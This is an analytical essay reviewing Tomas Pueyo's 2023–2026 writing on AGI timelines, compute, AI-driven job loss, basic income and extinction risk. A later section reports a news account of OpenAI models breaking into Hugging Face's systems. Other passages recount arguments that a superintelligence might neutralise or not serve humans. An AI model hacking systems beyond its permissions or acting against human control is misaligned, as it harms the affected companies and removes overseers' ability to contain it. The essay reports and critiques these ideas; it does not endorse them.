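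The philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of work fits METR's data fairly well. This simple model implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR found about a fifth, which suggests that the model slightly overstates AI reliability. The two horizons still grew at nearly the same rate, which supports Pueyo's view of the pace of progress.

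Real systems can also catch their errors. Pueyo (2026), in *AI in 2026*, cites a paper describing a system that completed a million-step task without a mistake by splitting it into tiny pieces and having several AI agents vote on each. If three agents each err independently on 1% of steps, at least two of them err on the same step only about 0.03% of the time, and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to about 2,300. The gain shrinks if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, and someone must first divide the task into small steps with definite answers.

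Pueyo goes further and says that an AI with an error rate near zero could chain unlimited reasoning steps and so effectively become a superintelligence. But open-ended research consists largely of choosing which steps are worth taking, and accuracy alone doesn't provide that ability. A pocket calculator, for example, almost never errs but can't choose which calculation is worth doing.

### Automating AI research

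Pueyo expected AI researchers to be replaced early because their work is entirely virtual, they know how to automate things with AI, and their employers have a strong incentive to let them. He took this argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*.

The evidence Pueyo found most revealing compared AI systems with human researchers on the same research problems. Models from 2024 outperformed the humans when both had two to four hours, but with more time the humans improved much faster and overtook them. He concluded that AI systems with longer time horizons would close the gap.

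Pueyo also listed how much code AI was writing, which ranged from 20–30% at Microsoft to 90% at Anthropic. These figures are a poor measure of the speed of research, as he half acknowledged by quoting a Reddit user who had started using AI every day. The user could finish a document in five minutes instead of two days, but then waited five days for a colleague to review it. If AI instantly did 90% of the work on a project and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go at most ten times faster, or twice as fast if AI did half. Pueyo expects AI to take over managers' work too, which would remove the limit, but then his forecast depends on automating a whole organisation and not only its researchers.

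### Soon or much later

Pueyo also borrowed Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI will come either within a few years or much later, because progress is unusually fast now and will slow down. Companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on AI, and researchers are using up the easiest improvements in chips and algorithms.

Suppose that effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every two years from the start of 2026 until 2030, and tenfold every decade after that. AGI would arrive in 2030 if it needs 100 times the starting level, in 2040 if it needs 1,000 times, and in 2050 if it needs 10,000 times. A forecast of 2030 would therefore be one decade too early if it underestimated the requirement by a factor of 10, and two decades too early if it did so by a factor of 100.

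So the argument supports a wide spread of dates, with many early ones and a long tail, and doesn't show whether AGI will come early or late. The blogger Scott Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions* has this shape, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 of AI able to do 90% of knowledge work. Pueyo concludes that AGI is just a few years away, which is a much narrower range than his argument supports. The argument also conflicts with his expectation that AI will speed up AI research, since faster research could prevent the slowdown the argument assumes.

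### Compute, chips and China

How long the fast period lasts depends largely on compute, the subject of *Compute—the Oil of the 21st Century* (2025), an essay for subscribers. Pueyo later summarised its finding as being that compute was growing tenfold every two years (about 3.2-fold a year) and that this growth had to continue.

Pueyo cites Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips as evidence that the trend was holding. Compared with the previous generation, they cut the cost of running a model by a factor of ten and the cost of training one by a factor of four. But a company can have cheaper computation without having more of it, or the reverse.

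In January 2025 Pueyo expected compute to be the tightest limit, but he was reassured by the number of firms competing with Nvidia, including AMD, Google and Cerebras. Most of these rivals, like Nvidia, design chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Having more designers will not lead to many more chips if they are all waiting for the same factories, and a war or blockade around Taiwan would disrupt nearly all of them at once.

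Pueyo was not worried about electricity at the time. American data centres would need about 200 more terawatt-hours by 2028, and he believed new solar and wind power was adding that much every year. By November he had told a reader that electricity was arguably a bigger constraint than data. In February 2026, in *Can We Build AI in Space?*, he judged that radiation, cooling and launch costs were manageable and that data centres in orbit would become competitive. Orbital data centres would have plentiful solar power but would need the same scarce chips.

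China complicates any plan to slow down. In 2023 Pueyo, citing Helen Toner, told a reader that poor data and censorship held back Chinese developers, and that they were fast followers, not leaders. R1 astonished him, but it fits that description, since it came out four months after the first version of o1. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the American ones, a lead that leaves little time for safety work.

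### What readers objected to

Several readers saw data as an obstacle. One wrote under the 2024 essay that models need exponentially more data for linear gains, which is close to what Kaplan's chart shows. Another made a similar point in November 2025, adding that developers had already used most of the good text on the internet. Pueyo told both that people learn from far less data than models do, so better training methods must be possible. He also told the first that some sources of data remained untapped, and the second that AI could generate training data. When a different reader pointed out that people also learn from their senses, Pueyo called it a good point and made a simpler claim instead, that a computer can do anything a physical brain can. That is a good reason to think AGI is possible, but it does not help predict when AGI will arrive.

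A reader of the November essay warned that exponential growth often turns into an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. But the reader did not claim to know where the ceiling was, and if progress flattened well above human level, the date of AGI would not change.

Another reader thought AGI impossible until models can learn after their training ends, since they retain nothing from one conversation to the next. Pueyo had listed learning by doing among the skills that models lack, but none of his charts measures it. Longer inputs help, and he had reported systems that could take in the equivalent of 750 novels at once. But giving a model a record of earlier work does not improve its skills the way practice improves a person's.

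Readers also distrusted the executives. Pueyo had listed their forecasts, from Elon Musk's end of 2025 or early 2026 to Demis Hassabis's five to ten years, and argued that their enormous spending showed they were sincere. One reader asked whether he would admit that they had an incentive to be optimistic. This is a strong objection, because heavy spending is evidence that executives are sincere but not that they are right. Another reader asked why Meta was paying AI researchers millions if they would soon be redundant. That argument is weak, since a company in a short race has good reason to pay the people who might win it.

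Hassabis, whom Pueyo had singled out in January as credible because Google DeepMind did not need to raise money, had also become more cautious. Pueyo had quoted him then as saying three to five years. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noticed something similar about Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose forecast was still two to three years 20 months after he first gave it. The same commenter cited a survey of AI experts, by Katja Grace and colleagues, whose median date for the automation of all human jobs was 2116. In the same survey, the experts' date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. Such a large gap between the answers to two similar questions is a reason to distrust the experts' dates as well.

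### The forecasts in December 2026

Musk's date and September 2026, the month forecast as most likely for weak AGI, have both passed without an AI that meets any of Pueyo's definitions. September 2026 is a poor test of the forecast, because even the most likely month had only a small share of the probability. The median date, the end of 2027, is still a year away, and most of the range Pueyo gave in January 2025 is still ahead.

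In January 2026, just before the paywall in *AI in 2026*, Pueyo wrote that one AI stood out and "might well be AGI". He also reported that AI was solving previously unsolved mathematical problems, although several of his readers had doubted two months earlier that such models could produce new ideas. This success may not carry over to AI research, because a computer can check a proof, while researchers have to test new training methods in slow and costly experiments.

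OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AGI means an AI that can replace AI researchers, this goal suggests that no model available in January 2026 was AGI. The 2028 date is still well within the range Pueyo gave in January 2025.

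## Lost jobs, government policy and the return to extinction risk, November 2025 to 2026

Ten days after telling readers that AGI was only a few years away, Pueyo published *When AI Takes Our Jobs* on 21 November 2025, about what AGI would do to workers. The essay opens in New York in 2035, when unemployment is 20%, with Alice, a marketing director who has replaced her whole team with software and earned her company millions. Then an android brings a dismissal notice to her door.

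Pueyo expects things to end well if humanity survives superintelligence. He reduces most scarcity to labour, energy, raw materials and land. AI and robots would supply the labour. Greater intelligence would make energy almost free, and cheap energy would make materials easier to mine, recycle or even transmute. Land is already cheap outside cities and coasts, and people without jobs would have less reason to live in cities. Only other people's company and esteem would stay scarce. He worries about the transition, when machines can do every human task but have replaced only some workers.

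### The spiral

In Pueyo's account, new graduates and less productive staff lose their jobs first, followed by middle managers like Alice. The best workers keep theirs and earn far more, because AI multiplies what they can do. Pueyo wrote about the highest earners again in January 2026 in *The $100M Worker*, which covers technology companies that offer staff more than $100 million.

Pueyo expects the losers to vote for redistribution and for politicians like Zohran Mamdani, the socialist elected mayor of New York. In his scenario, governments raise taxes on the workers and entrepreneurs who are still doing well, and those people move to Texas, Puerto Rico, Dubai or Singapore. Revenue falls but spending does not, so governments borrow or print money. Inflation and defaults follow, firms close or stop investing, and more people lose their jobs, which starts the cycle again.

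Each step is plausible, but the process continues unchecked only if each round does at least as much damage as the last. That depends heavily on how many taxpayers leave, and Pueyo gives no figures. Raising a tax rate from 40% to 50% loses money only if more than a fifth of the taxed income disappears. Some software founders will certainly move, but revenue can still rise if a few well-known ones leave for Dubai. Their customers stay behind, and a government can tax what those customers buy. Pueyo made this point five days later, when discussing European plans to tax digital services.

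In the autumn of 2026, France became a partial test of Pueyo's spiral, as debt, unrest and political anger appeared together there. In *What's the Matter With France?*, Krugman (2026) described a sudden jump in the government's borrowing costs, driven largely by fear of default, along with large student demonstrations and a poll lead for Marine Le Pen of the hard right. Insurance against a French default still cost far less than it had for southern European countries in the euro crisis.

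The cause was different, though. Interest rates were rising around the world, which Baker (2026), in *France's Debt Problem is an AI Problem*, attributes mainly to the huge demand for investment in AI, not to lost jobs. He adds that France cannot print its own currency, so its finances are more like Florida's than the United States'. Pueyo's argument that debt leads to money printing therefore does not work for a single country in the euro area, which would have to cut spending, raise taxes, find outside help or default. The party gaining most from the anger was also not socialist. Baker thinks the AI boom will solve the debt problem one way or another. If AI raises productivity as much as its developers hope, the extra output will make the debt easier to manage, as long as the state can tax it.

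### The revolutions of 1848 and the countries hit last

Pueyo cites the precedent of 1848, when French workers in desperate conditions revolted and the unrest spread across Europe. He argues that the Industrial Revolution had created so many losers that they rose up and devised communism to take power from the winners.

The comparison shows how quickly economic distress can bring down a government, but it is weak evidence about automation. Harvests had failed in the preceding years, and many of the rebels wanted constitutions or national independence. Britain, the most industrialised country, had no revolution, while Pueyo's list includes Poland and Moldova, which had little industry. Marx and Engels had finished the *Communist Manifesto* before the fighting in Paris began. Pueyo grants that the economic trigger was different, which leaves the more modest claim that poverty during a big economic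 shift is dangerous.

He expects the United States and China to hold out longest because both have large and varied economies. The United States also controls most of the income from AI and can tax it. Its investors would be reluctant to leave such a big and isolated country, its states compete to keep taxes low, and its culture is hostile to socialism. China already redistributes wealth and restricts the movement of people and money. Europe, Canada and Australia have fewer of these defences.

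This is reasonable for national taxes, but states compete with each other, and leaving a state is easier than leaving a country. A New Yorker can move to Texas without a visa, a new language or a new currency, so by Pueyo's logic New York City, which elected Mamdani, should be in trouble before France is.

### Cowen's bottlenecks

Pueyo takes one objection to this forecast especially seriously, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen but states in his own words. The objection is that when one bottleneck disappears, progress continues only until it reaches the next. Cheap intelligence would not speed up housing permits, drug approvals or environmental reviews, so the world after AGI would look much like the present one. According to Pueyo, this is why economists expect AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, while people who work in AI expect it to add three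 to five. After ten years, the economy would be about 5% larger than without AI under the first estimate, and between a third and 60% larger under the second.

Pueyo answers that regulations survive because a small group cares intensely about each one and everyone else cares too little to fight it. He asks whether these rules would be repealed faster once AI can do the work of lobbyists and campaigners.

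This argument has some merit. Suppose a new block of flats would cost one homeowner $50,000 and save a thousand renters $100 each. The renters have twice as much at stake in total, but none of them will spend a week fighting for $100. If an AI could do the organising for a dollar, they might campaign for the flats. But the homeowner could use the same AI to file more objections, and neither side can automate the council's vote.

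Five days later, Pueyo came close to conceding the point. He predicted that even in a world with superintelligence, residents would still block new homes in some places, keeping prices very high. Bottlenecks would also slow the layoffs wherever the law requires a licensed person to do the work, which would give governments more time than they have in his spiral.

To show that very fast growth is possible, Pueyo says that GDP per person doubled between 1934 and 1944, growing by an average of 7.2% a year. The arithmetic is right, but 1934 was close to the bottom of the Great Depression and 1944 was close to the peak of war production. Part of the growth came from bringing idle workers and factories back into use, and much of the new output was weapons. The example is more useful against Cowen than as a growth forecast, because it shows that a government can overcome ordinary obstacles when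 it is determined to, although in this case the determination came from a world war.

He also says that someone in 1700 would have laughed at the idea of economies growing by 2% per person for 250 years. At that rate, people would have become about 140 times as rich. The countries that industrialised first gained much less, because their growth was slower for most of the first century. Growth sped up dramatically after 1700, as he says, but the change took generations.

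### A basic income and how to pay for it

Pueyo set out his remedies on 26 November in *AI: How Do We Avoid Societal Collapse and Build a Utopia?* He starts from a world just short of full abundance and works backwards. In that world, machines do all the work, but iron used for computers can't also be used for power plants or new land. He keeps money and markets because prices show what people want most. No one's work is needed, so wages can't determine who gets what. Instead, everyone receives the same universal basic income (UBI), with extra for people with disabilities.

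In his illustration, the UBI is $10,000 a month, a five-bedroom house outside Paris costs $100,000, and an apartment in central Manhattan costs $100 million. Someone living on the UBI could buy the house with ten months' income but would need 833 years' income to buy the apartment. Apartments in Manhattan would therefore stay mostly with their existing owners, and then with their heirs. Equal incomes would leave old fortunes in place, and those fortunes would matter most for buying the few things that machines cannot make.

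The harder case comes earlier, when machines have taken 90% of jobs and society still needs nurses, electricians and entrepreneurs. Pueyo suggests a UBI of about $1,000 a month at that stage, low enough that people still want those jobs. He imagines lunch at $1, rent at $200 a month, and electricity, phone and internet at $30 a month together. At those prices, someone who ate three such meals a day would have about $680 left each month. He wants the entrepreneurs who automate each industry to become extremely rich, so that others copy them and competition lowers prices.

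Most of the cost would fall on very few people. Pueyo says that 10% of the population would have to support the other 90%, which he calls eight times less viable than today, when about 45% work. Each worker now supports about 1.2 other people and would then support nine, so his figure is roughly right. But if 90% of today's jobs disappeared, only 4.5% of the population would still be working, and each of them would support 21 others. Neither ratio shows whether the system is affordable, because machines would produce most of the output and affordability would depend on how much of it a government could tax.

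Pueyo's other figure has a similar problem. He asked the chatbot Grok for the combined free cash flow of seven big American technology companies in 2025, and it estimated $450 billion, or about $110 a month for each US resident. A UBI of $1,000 a month would cost around $4.1 trillion a year, nine times as much. But these companies earned that money in an economy where people did most of the work. If their machines did 90% of it, either the companies would earn far more or competition would lower prices, so each dollar of UBI would buy more.

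Pueyo rejects a tax on robots partly because nobody can say what counts as a robot. It could be a humanoid, a large machine that does the work of ten people, or a million linked software agents. This objection is strong. He also objects that the tax would slow automation, which is persuasive only if faster automation is good for the people losing their jobs.

Pueyo prefers to tax land, which cannot be moved abroad, and thinks the cleverest method is a Harberger tax. Each owner declares what a property is worth, pays tax on that value, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. An owner who declares $500,000 at a 2% rate pays $10,000 a year. Declaring $300,000 would save $4,000 a year but would let a stranger buy the property for that price. The tax discourages false valuations, but a family could lose its home to any richer bidder. The tax also fits awkwardly with his forecast that cities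 will become less useful, which would lower the value of the most valuable land he wants to tax.

He also considers a national wealth fund that buys shares in AI companies now and pays out the dividends later. This would avoid the problem of taxpayers moving abroad, since a shareholder gets paid wherever the founder lives. At a 4% return, paying each person $1,000 a month requires a fund of about $300,000 per person. Norway's fund is already about that size, but Norway built it from decades of oil income, and a country starting today would have only a few years on Pueyo's timeline. He doubts that governments have the discipline for it and does not expect any party to propose one yet.

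Cowen thinks that voters would reject a UBI as unfair and that governments will expand disability benefits, pensions, tax credits and free services instead. Pueyo believes a UBI would be easy to sell but agrees that countries are already moving towards one under other names. He wants governments to simplify these benefits, cut pensions, raise the retirement age and make students pay for university. Raising the retirement age is an odd choice during mass unemployment, because it would keep more older workers competing for the few remaining jobs. His call to bring down the cost of housing, healthcare and education makes much more sense. A UBI of $1,000 would not cover the rent of someone still paying $1,500, so the plan depends on removing the bottlenecks Cowen described.

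The next day, in *If I Were King, How Would I Prepare for AI?*, an essay for subscribers, Pueyo (2025) imagined himself as the monarch of a medium-sized developed country so that he could set politics aside and concentrate on the measures. But voters and interest groups drive most of the spiral he describes, so a policy that only a king could adopt would not stop it.

### Who gains, and whom the machines serve

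Both essays assume that AI continues to do what people want. A reader of the first called this a childhood belief and said the real question was why a superintelligence would choose to serve people. The reader listed four futures as more likely. AI might keep people like house cats, manage them strictly, give governments unprecedented control over them, or build a civilisation that did not need them. The reader also argued that scarcity would continue in a different form, because computing power, strategic land and control would still be worth fighting over.

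The reader's main evidence was that humans had remade the world at the expense of weaker species. This comparison is weaker evidence than the reader thought, because evolution shaped humans to compete, while developers train AI to be useful. But Pueyo can't easily dismiss it, because he argued in 2023 that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to neutralise humans. His price system works only if the machines care what people are willing to pay for.

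A former machine learning engineer raised the same problem under Pueyo's second essay, which had called for as much automation as possible, as fast as possible. The engineer wrote that this no longer makes sense once the risk of extinction is included, and cited the Grok "MechaHitler" incident and the $200 million Pentagon contract that Grok's developer, xAI, received about a week later. The engineer also recalled that Americans took COVID seriously only when their own hospitals filled up, which is much the same complaint that had made Pueyo famous in 2020.

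Pueyo's position is easier to defend if automation means using existing AI. A country could do that quickly while developers built more powerful models more slowly, which would fit his 2023 preference for slowing down slightly. He does not draw this distinction in the essay, and it is hard to maintain in practice because the profits from automating jobs pay for the next models.

Even obedient machines might serve only their owners. Workers can strike, quit or move, which gives employers and governments a reason to treat them well, but people who live on a UBI depend on whoever pays it. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes to address this concern by keeping people economically relevant. Developers would first build AI that extends what workers can do, and later AI that answers to individual users, so that everyone has some control over the new economy. Pueyo would instead let people become economically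 irrelevant and then compensate them. Of his proposals, the wealth fund comes closest to meeting the objection because it would make people owners, although a government would still control the fund.

### The summer of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Pueyo returned to the risk of extinction in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, subtitled "AGI Dispatch Summer 2026". Eight days earlier, Nolan (2026) had reported in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Experts called the break-in a wake-up call, and Nolan warned that more concerning behaviour might follow.

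The break-in supports Pueyo's doubts about containment, because models well short of superintelligence got into another company's systems. It is much weaker evidence that AI would kill everyone, since hacking a company is very different from trying to wipe out humanity. The failure was also discovered, which gives developers the kind of practice Pueyo had thought they would not get, though this reduces the danger only if they change what they do.

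### Pueyo's autumn essays

By November Pueyo was teaching readers to work the way he had imagined Alice working. In *How I Use AI*, Pueyo (2026) describes having a dozen conversations a day with ChatGPT, his main research tool, and advises readers to act as the boss of the AI's boss. He had used it for an article called *Will AI Save France from Bankruptcy?* and to research the 30 jobs AI is most likely to eliminate. Because he had trouble with ChatGPT's figures on vaudeville in 2023, using it this heavily for research makes checking the sources more important. He recommends slower, more thorough settings for difficult questions, which should help.

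On 4 December Pueyo (2026), in *The Dawn of Magic*, placed AI at the end of a history that begins with the first DNA. He drew on the economist Robin Hanson, who describes growth as a series of accelerations. DNA strands doubled in length every 400 million years, brains doubled in size every 35 million years, and the number of early humans doubled every 250,000 years. Farming populations then doubled every thousand years and the industrial economy about every 20. Since the 1950s, transistors have allowed what Pueyo calls a doubling of intelligence every two years.

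The series is striking, but it combines different quantities: the length of a molecule, the size of an organ, a headcount, an economy and the power of a chip. Other choices could produce a different curve. The last two entries also overlap. Chips have been doubling in power for about seventy years, and the world economy still takes around 20 years or more to double. Faster computing has not so far made everything else grow as fast. Cowen's bottlenecks would lead one to expect this lag.
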